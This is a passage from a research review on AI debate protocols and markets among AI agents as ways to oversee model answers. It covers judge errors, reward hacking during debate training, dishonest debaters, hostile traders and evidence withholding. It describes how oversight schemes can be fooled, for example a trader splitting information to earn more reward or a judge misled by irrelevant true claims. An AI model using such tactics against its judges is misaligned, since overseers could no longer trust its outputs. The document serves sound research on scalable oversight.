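| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

The figure for 20 checks comes from only 39 debates, compared with 318 for each of the other figures. A judge that was wrong 7% of the time would have about a one in 17 chance of making no mistakes in 39 debates, so the sample is too small to show that 20 checks are better than none.

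About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes began when the fact-checker called one of the honest debater's claims false, even though it was at least roughly true. In one case, the judge asked whether the description said that a group had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but not whether anyone disputed it. The fact-checker should have replied "not addressed", but it replied "no", which made the honest debater look unreliable.

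About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes began with a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater. The fact-checker confirmed the claim, and the judge concluded that the dishonest debater had the better argument. A more accurate fact-checker would not solve this problem, but Li and colleagues' protocol reduces it by checking only subclaims that together imply the answer.

The larger judge was right 98% of the time without any checks, although it knew nothing about the fictional continents. The dishonest arguments must often have been recognisably weaker, so the results could differ with more skilful liars.

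### Judges who already trust the answer

Checking a claim may also make human judges more confident in an error. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 freelancers to judge answers about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question and knew that GPT-4 was usually right. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes.

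On average, this research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Some participants said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as evidence for it. They were right about 74% of the time, about as often as if they had accepted every answer, since GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to research, but these did not improve their overall accuracy. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions for the wrongly answered questions were likely to help.

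Recchia and colleagues tested debate only in a preliminary experiment, with 192 people and the weaker GPT-3.5. All participants talked to the model, and half also read one argument for each possible answer. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the other participants and 75% for the model alone. The researchers caution that debates with several turns might work better.

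The human judges in the study by Carro and colleagues did benefit from such debates, even though about half of them began with a false belief. When they heard a single adviser instead of a debate, their accuracy hardly changed, going from 51% to 49%. Judges who were less confident at the start gained more from debate. The two studies used different questions and models, but together they suggest that hearing an opposing debater may help a biased judge more than having time for research.

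### Training models to debate

Most of these experiments use models not trained to debate, while the theory concerns debaters that have learned good strategies. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models to debate, using an AI judge's verdicts as the reward. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task well. In one comparison, a weakened judge also heard the first debater's rebuttal to the critic. The rebuttal raised accuracy almost to that of a normal judge that heard only the answer and the critic's reply.

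Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no difference in their experiments, but they left open whether rebuttals would matter in training. The new result is some evidence that they do. Even with the rebuttal, though, the judge became less reliable as training continued. The match between its verdicts and the truth declined about as quickly as it did for the normal judge without the rebuttal.

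Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models for prover-estimator debate, using questions about long reading passages. Their main experiments used Llama 3.2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model, and larger models checked the final subclaims. The estimator's accuracy at predicting whether subclaims were true stayed at around 60%, with no clear upward trend, and the prover barely changed. In a sample debate after training a 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave them probabilities near 0.5, even though it had access to the passage.

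Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did not learn reliably either. Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory do not translate well into what models learn, and that model size, which they list as a limitation, is not the only problem. Training updated the prover only every fifth iteration, or about 20 times in a run of 100, so it had little chance to learn. A model that can't divide a claim into relevant parts is also a poor test of a method that depends on doing so. The debates were too short to test whether the protocol can handle obfuscated arguments, as it was designed to do.

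### Measuring coherence as well as accuracy

Most of these experiments measure how often answers or verdicts are right, which is weak evidence of whether they are coherent. For example, a judge might give a 70% probability that a drug works after one debate, and a 45% probability that it doesn't work after another. If the drug does work, an accuracy test would count both verdicts as correct, because each favors the drug working. But the two probabilities add up to 115%, so a bettor could guarantee a profit by betting against both at the judge's odds.

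A direct test would use sets of logically related questions, like the 14 events in Andrews and Sarkar's stock experiment. The judge would give a probability for each event in a separate session, both before and after a debate about it. Researchers could calculate the arbitrage profit at each stage. They would need to compare the change with the change when the judge reconsiders without a debate, reads one-sided advice, or averages its answers with those of a panel. They would also need to check that the judge's answers did not become less accurate.

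A debater who sees only one question can't point out that the judge's answer contradicts one the judge gave to another question. Researchers could therefore run some debates in which the debaters can see and quote the judge's earlier answers, and others in which they can't. They could do the same with the opponent's answers to related questions, which would test the kind of cross-examination that Barnes and colleagues proposed. They could also plant contradictions and count separately how often a debater notices one and how often the judge corrects it.

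## Designs and tests of markets among AI agents

In a market, an agent that finds a mistake can bet on the correction and move the price without having to win an argument about it. But somebody must decide what the bets pay, which is hard when nobody knows the right answer. Researchers have proposed settling such bets with a person's considered opinion, a known answer, or evidence that the traders collect themselves.

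### Betting on what a person will conclude

In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger (2020) proposes training two models together. A "market maker" predicts what a person will end up thinking about a question, and a "trader" supplies arguments that change the prediction.

1. The market maker predicts the probability that the person will end up giving to "yes".

2. The trader writes an argument meant to move the person's opinion as far as possible from that prediction.

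3. The market maker reads the argument and predicts again. The bigger the change, the bigger the trader's reward.

4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the prediction stops changing or the exchange reaches a set length.

5. The person reads all the arguments and gives a final probability. The market maker's reward depends on how close its predictions were to this figure.

The developers then keep the market maker and discard the trader.

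The idea comes from a market in which a trader can influence the event it bets on. Suppose a "yes" ticket costs $p$ and the trader can change the event's probability to $q$. The expected return per dollar is $(q-p)/p$ from buying "yes" if $q$ is above $p$, and $(p-q)/(1-p)$ from buying "no" if it is below. At a price of 60 cents, raising the probability to 80% returns 33%, and lowering it to 40% returns 50%. A stable price therefore suggests that no trader has an action left that would move the probability much. In Hubinger's scheme, the event is the person's opinion and the actions are arguments.

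The trader must optimize only for its next reward. Otherwise it could raise the prediction from 50% to 80% by presenting half of the information, then lower it to 40% by presenting the rest. It would be rewarded for 70 points of movement, instead of the 10 it would get for presenting everything at once. Hubinger thinks developers could check for this kind of planning more easily than they could check that a debater optimizes only for the current debate.

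### Why a stable belief can be false

When the prediction stops changing, the trader can find no further argument that would change it much. Hubinger accepts that the prediction may still be false if people find false arguments more convincing than true ones. Cross-examination may help, since a later trader can question a copy of an earlier one and earn a reward by exposing a lie.

A prediction can also be wrong when every argument is true. In an example adapted from the discussion of the proposal, 70 of 100 tossed coins have landed heads. The trader can reveal ten coins, chosen at random, and the person assumes that half of the unseen coins are heads. The person sees about seven heads and concludes that the total is 7 + 45 = 52. A market maker that knows the true number is 70 earns more by predicting 52.

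The amount a person can read is another limit. One reply to the post describes a person who can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of a long list. For 1,024 numbers, a debate can narrow a disagreement to a single addition in about ten rounds, but market making needs roughly a thousand arguments because the person has no reason to trust the trader's claim about the sum of half the list.

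Hubinger answered that the trader could quote the market maker's predictions for the two halves, so the person would only have to check one addition. This links related questions, but the links can be circular. The market maker might predict that 2 + 5 = 8 and that 8 − 5 = 2. Each prediction supports the other, and a person who can check only the step between them will accept both. Because the two errors are consistent, a trader cannot expose them by looking for a contradiction.

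### Market making with language models

*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) showed on a small scale that open-weight models could play both market maker and trader without being trained to do so. Gho and colleagues ran a larger test in November 2025, also without training. The same model played both roles, and no person took part. The exchange ended after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three predictions were within 20 percentage points of each other.

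The questions covered common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), moral dilemmas from online forums, general knowledge, and two kinds of ethical judgment. The table shows the change in accuracy from the first judgment to the last, in percentage points, for five of the 16 models.

| Model | Misconceptions | Dilemmas | General knowledge | Everyday ethics | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 13.7 | 12.0 | 14.7 | 11.3 | 18.2 |
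| Qwen3 235B | 5.7 | 13.0 | 6.2 | 6.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.5 | 1.6 | -1.2 | 1.7 | -0.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.5 | -3.3 | -0.5 | -0.4 | -0.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 17.0 | 4.3 | 1.2 | -1.4 | -1.6 |

Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and task. It rose most for medium-sized Qwen models. Gho and colleagues suggest that larger models had less room to improve and that the smallest could not use the arguments well.

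These results are weak evidence about Hubinger's proposal, because the models received instructions instead of rewards and did not predict any person's opinion. The comparison with the first judgment also doesn't separate the effect of the trader from the effect of thinking again. The stopping rule is loose enough that predictions of 45%, 55% and 64% would count as settled, even though the verdict changes from no to yes and the figure is still rising.

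### Paying for context that the buyer doesn't know is missing

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extend market making in 2026 from yes-or-no questions to any choice, such as which treatment to give a patient. Their scheme, introduced earlier, pays agents for information only at the end. Let $a_n$ be the choice that the evaluator would make after the $n$th piece of information, and $U$ the value of a choice. When nobody wants to add anything more, the $n$th agent receives

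$$R_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\,U(a_n) - U(a_{n-1}) \mid \text{all the information}\,\right] - \text{cost}_n.$$

In the earlier example, a striking fact raised an estimate from 10% to 40%, but only to 20% when presented in context. The table gives the rewards under a logarithmic score, ignoring costs.

| What the first agent supplies | Reward if paid at once | Reward if paid at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The striking fact alone | 0.311 | -0.047 |
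| The fact with its context | 0.044 | 0.044 |

The second column assumes that another agent adds the missing context, which earns that agent 0.092. The evaluator doesn't have to suspect that something is missing, as long as some agent knows the context and can supply it cheaply. In equilibrium, the first agent supplies information that no later agent can profitably add to, and the others stay silent. That information may not be the best available, as the earlier costly-refutation example showed.

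Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also design a market for existing information. Buyers can't judge information without seeing it, but once they have seen it, they don't need to pay for it. An earlier scheme let an AI agent inspect the offers and pass on to the buyer only what it bought. But that agent may also lack the context to judge the offers, so the new protocol lets it buy information about them before choosing.

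In their example, a buyer can eat rice, raw legumes or boiled legumes. Boiled legumes are best and raw ones are toxic. The buyer's agent is offered information that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy, and then that boiling removes the toxins. If the agent uses this last fact only to judge the other offers, the buyer never learns about boiling and eats rice. The protocol therefore passes everything that the agent bought on to the final decision.

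A theorem shows that, before seeing the offers, a buyer would expect to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other protocol that uses only purchased information. The theorem assumes a perfectly rational buyer, whose probabilities are already coherent, so it doesn't show that the market would correct an incoherent buyer. The protocol exists as working software, but the researchers report no test of whether it improves decisions.

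### Many traders built on one model

Several AI platforms could let thousands of agents trade, but the agents might all run on the same model. In a June 2026 study, Begin and colleagues tested how accurate such a market is. Copies of Llama 3.1 8B traded on 50 TruthfulQA questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error.

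Markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents were about equally accurate, at 66% to 70%. The often-quoted figure that 1,000 agents are equivalent to only 1.4 forecasters is extrapolated from the formula for the effective number of forecasters. The largest market tested had 40 agents.

To find the cause, Begin and colleagues compared the same models before and after preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers that people or other models preferred. The last columns give the effective number for ten agents.

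| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Ten agents worth, before | Ten agents worth, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3 8B (Princeton version) | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% | 3.8 | 1.5 |

Preference training made the copies more alike, but this isn't necessarily a loss. The Tulu 70B agents became less varied and much more accurate. Copies that read the same question differ only through the randomness in how the model picks words, so the correlation mostly measures how often the model repeats itself. A model that guessed at random would make independent errors despite having no knowledge, and the Princeton model was close to guessing before its preference training. Similarly, adding a lot of randomness to Llama's answers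 raised the effective number to 3.4 but lowered accuracy to 62%.

Mixing models helped more than adding copies. Agents from different model families had an average correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.68 for copies. At a correlation of 0.40, ten agents, each from a different family, would be worth about 2.2 independent agents. Five copies each of Llama and Qwen2.5, with average correlations of 0.60 within a family and 0.40 between families, would be worth about 1.9. Begin and colleagues report about 2.3 for a mix of these two, so Llama and Qwen2.5 may share fewer errors than most pairs. Giving copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without a measurable loss of accuracy.

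The market did better than discussion when most agents were hostile. With nine of ten agents told to bet against the truth, the market was right 60% of the time, compared with 44% for a discussion with nine hostile agents. In the market, an honest trader saw the others' prices but not their misleading arguments. With one hostile agent out of ten, discussion did better, at 74% to the market's 68%.

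### Working out what other traders know

A market is more useful when its traders hold different information. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) ran more than 4,000 markets, each with three AI traders who took turns trading. Three yes-or-no signals determined what a ticket paid, and each trader saw only some of them. Together, the traders always had enough information to work out the payout.

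In the easiest version, each trader saw one signal, and the ticket paid if at least two signals were yes. In the hardest, each trader saw two signals, and the ticket paid if exactly two of the three were yes. All three were yes, so the ticket was worthless. The first trader sees two yeses and sets the price at 50%, and the second does the same. The third trader also sees two yeses, but can't see the remaining signal. If that signal were a no, the second trader could have worked out the answer from the first trader's price and would have raised the price to 100%. Because the price stayed at 50%, the signal must be a yes, and the third trader should sell until the price is zero.

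The median market gave the right answer a probability of almost 1 in the two easier versions, 0.73 in the third and 0.50 in the hardest. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest models when Galanis tested them in April 2026, did better in all but the hardest version. In that version, their prices were near 50% instead of confidently wrong.

Letting traders post public comments did not measurably improve prices, although honest comments would have solved every version at once. In 99% of the markets, traders on average wrote much less in public than in their private notes. Extra trading rounds made no clear difference either.

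Agents must also turn good information into trades. In a preliminary test with a modest sample, *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) held the forecasts fixed and found that rules for choosing and sizing bets changed an agent's results considerably. Late settlement may keep cautious agents out of a market altogether. In pilot runs for *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), agents based on GPT-5.2 with a low tolerance for risk put most or all of their money into other investments.

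### Learning how much to stake

A wagering mechanism asks each agent for a prediction and a stake, and gives more weight to predictions with larger stakes. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, let models learn their stakes from past payouts. An agent that stakes $w$ receives

$$w\,(s - b - c\,w),$$

where $s$ is the score of its prediction, $b$ is a benchmark based only on the other agents, and $c$ sets a charge that rises with the stake. An agent that expects to beat the benchmark by $A$ does best by staking $A/2c$, or nothing if $A$ is negative. Because the stake only multiplies the score, honest predictions are best whatever the stake.

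Each model kept its usual answers, and a small added network learned to set the stake from the model's internal activity. In the first two tests below, copies of one medical model answered research questions, and only one copy saw the relevant abstract. In the other tests, four different models answered without extra information.

| Test | Simple average | Learned stakes | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
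| PubMedQA, 4 copies | 71.7% | 87.0% | 87.6% (with the abstract) |
| PubMedQA, 8 copies | 67.2% | 87.1% | 87.6% (with the abstract) |
| MedMCQA, medical exams | 76.5% | 81.2% | 79.8% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 85.2% | 86.8% | 87.2% |
| ARC-Challenge, science | 87.4% | 89.9% | 90.4% |

Learned stakes clearly beat simple averaging when one copy knew more than the others. The advantage was smaller with different models, and the best single model did slightly better than learned stakes on two of the three tests. Higher accuracy did not always bring better probabilities. With four copies on PubMedQA, the stated probabilities were off by an average of 9.8 points with learned stakes and 2.3 with simple averaging.

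Stakes based on confidence alone can favour the wrong agent. Luo and colleagues built forecasting questions where evidence often made the informed model less sure. Weighting by confidence scored 44 on a 0-to-100 measure of distance from the correct probabilities, compared with 33 for simple averaging and 9 for learned stakes.

Some models can size bets sensibly without such training. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had three models bet fictional coins on whether other models would solve mathematics and logic problems. Bets of at least 40,000 coins were right 99% of the time (168 of 170), and bets of up to 1,000 coins were right 74% of the time. Overall accuracy was 81.5% with betting and 79.1% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The Llama traders in the study by Begin and colleagues were much worse at judging their own accuracy, stating confidence of 90% to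 100% however accurate they were.

One version of the wagering mechanism lets an agent profit from other agents' disagreement without knowing anything about the event. Suppose the benchmark is the average score of two other agents with equal stakes, who give an event probabilities of 80% and 40%. If the event happens, an agent that reports 60% has a squared error of 0.16, compared with an average of 0.20 for the others. If it doesn't happen, the errors are 0.36 and 0.40. The agent beats the benchmark by 0.04 either way, so it is sure to profit if its stake is small enough. A second version removes this opportunity by scoring the others' average prediction instead of averaging their scores.

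Learned stakes can also create contradictions between answers to related questions. Suppose one model gives a claim 80% and its negation 20%, and another gives them 40% and 60%. Both models are coherent, and so is any weighted average that uses the same weights for both questions. But if the first model has three quarters of the weight on the claim and half on the negation, the combined probabilities are 70% and 40%, which add up to 110%.

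### Settling a market with evidence

*Evidence Markets* proposes a market for questions that no outside event will answer, such as which of two AI models is better at a task. Traders can submit evidence as well as bets. In this case, the evidence is a set of test questions with answers, and the market settles once it has collected a chosen number, $K$. If the models answer shares $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ of the questions correctly, the first wins with probability

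$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_1-\theta_2)/\tau}}.$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how random the result is. The designer adds randomness because traders could otherwise gain by withholding evidence that hurts their bets. If $\tau$ is 1, the proof guarantees that a trader who holds a tenth of the evidence can shift the winning probability by at most five percentage points. But at that setting, a model that answers 70% of the questions correctly beats one that answers 60% correctly only 52.5% of the time. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.1 would raise this to 73%, but would make the guarantee too weak to be useful.

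The price therefore estimates the result of a lottery, so it may stay near 50% even when one model is clearly better. The sponsor can instead compare the models' scores on the collected questions. The evidence is then the valuable product, and the market is mainly a way to pay for it.

The sponsor pays more for evidence when the market is uncertain, about 3.5 times as much for the same improvement at a price of 50% as at 95%. A trader who disagrees with a confident crowd can still profit by moving the price, but only if the market settles in line with the new evidence.

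When a market has no outside outcome to settle against, whoever checks the evidence has to catch what is false. The proofs about withholding assume that traders do not fabricate evidence. *Evidence Markets* proposes an AI judge as the default checker and lets traders stake money on a challenge. If the judge and the traders share a misconception, the market can settle on false answers and pay the traders who were wrong.

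### Related questions in separate markets

None of these designs automatically keeps the answers to separate questions consistent.

| Design | What links related questions | Who pays for corrections | When settlement comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market making | Only arguments that quote other predictions | The developer, through training rewards | When the person gives a final opinion |
| Recursive information markets | Only an evaluator who treats them as one decision | The buyer or developer | When no agent adds anything more |
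| Trading among copies | Nothing | Losing traders and the sponsor | When the answer is known |
| Learned stakes | Nothing | Losing agents and the sponsor | When the answer is known |
| Evidence markets | Only a market that includes all the alternatives | Losing traders and the sponsor | When enough evidence has arrived |

Each market's price can therefore settle while contradicting another's. On Polymarket, traders can sometimes exchange related tickets for each other, but the AI markets don't offer this. Such exchanges would first require someone to find the related questions. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to find them on Polymarket, asking it to assume that one outcome was true and identify which others could still be true. The model sometimes got stuck and gave no usable answer.

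A trader who finds contradictory prices can still lose money, because the markets may settle incoherently. Suppose a ticket on a claim costs 60 cents and a ticket on its negation costs 50 cents. If the true answer settles both markets, a trader can sell both tickets for \$1.10 and pay out \$1. But two evidence markets could collect different evidence and both settle on "yes", and the trader would then pay out \$2 and lose 90 cents. In market making, if a person ends up believing the claim at 60% and its negation at 50%, those are the correct predictions, and the market maker would lose reward by reporting a coherent pair.

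No published experiment seems to have measured coherence across related markets among AI agents. The closest measurements are of single models. Andrews and Sarkar, for example, found that showing a model two stocks instead of one made its answers about a single stock less coherent. Agents could bring such contradictions into a market, but it is unknown whether trading would remove them.

Galanis's results suggest how large a contradiction might be. In three of the four versions, all the signals were yes. The median price was almost \$1 for "at least two yeses", 73 cents for "three yeses" and 50 cents for "exactly two yeses". The last two prices should add up to the first, but they total \$1.23. A trader with access to all three markets could have bought the first ticket, sold the other two and kept about 23 cents. This is only an illustration, since the medians come from separate markets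 and the traders in the "exactly two yeses" market saw different signals.

A proper test could run the three markets simultaneously with the same agents and signals. Researchers could compare the arbitrage profit before and after trading, as in the test suggested for debates. In some runs, each agent would trade in only one market, and in others it could trade in all three. The difference between the two kinds of runs would show how much of the contradiction remains because no agent can bet against it.
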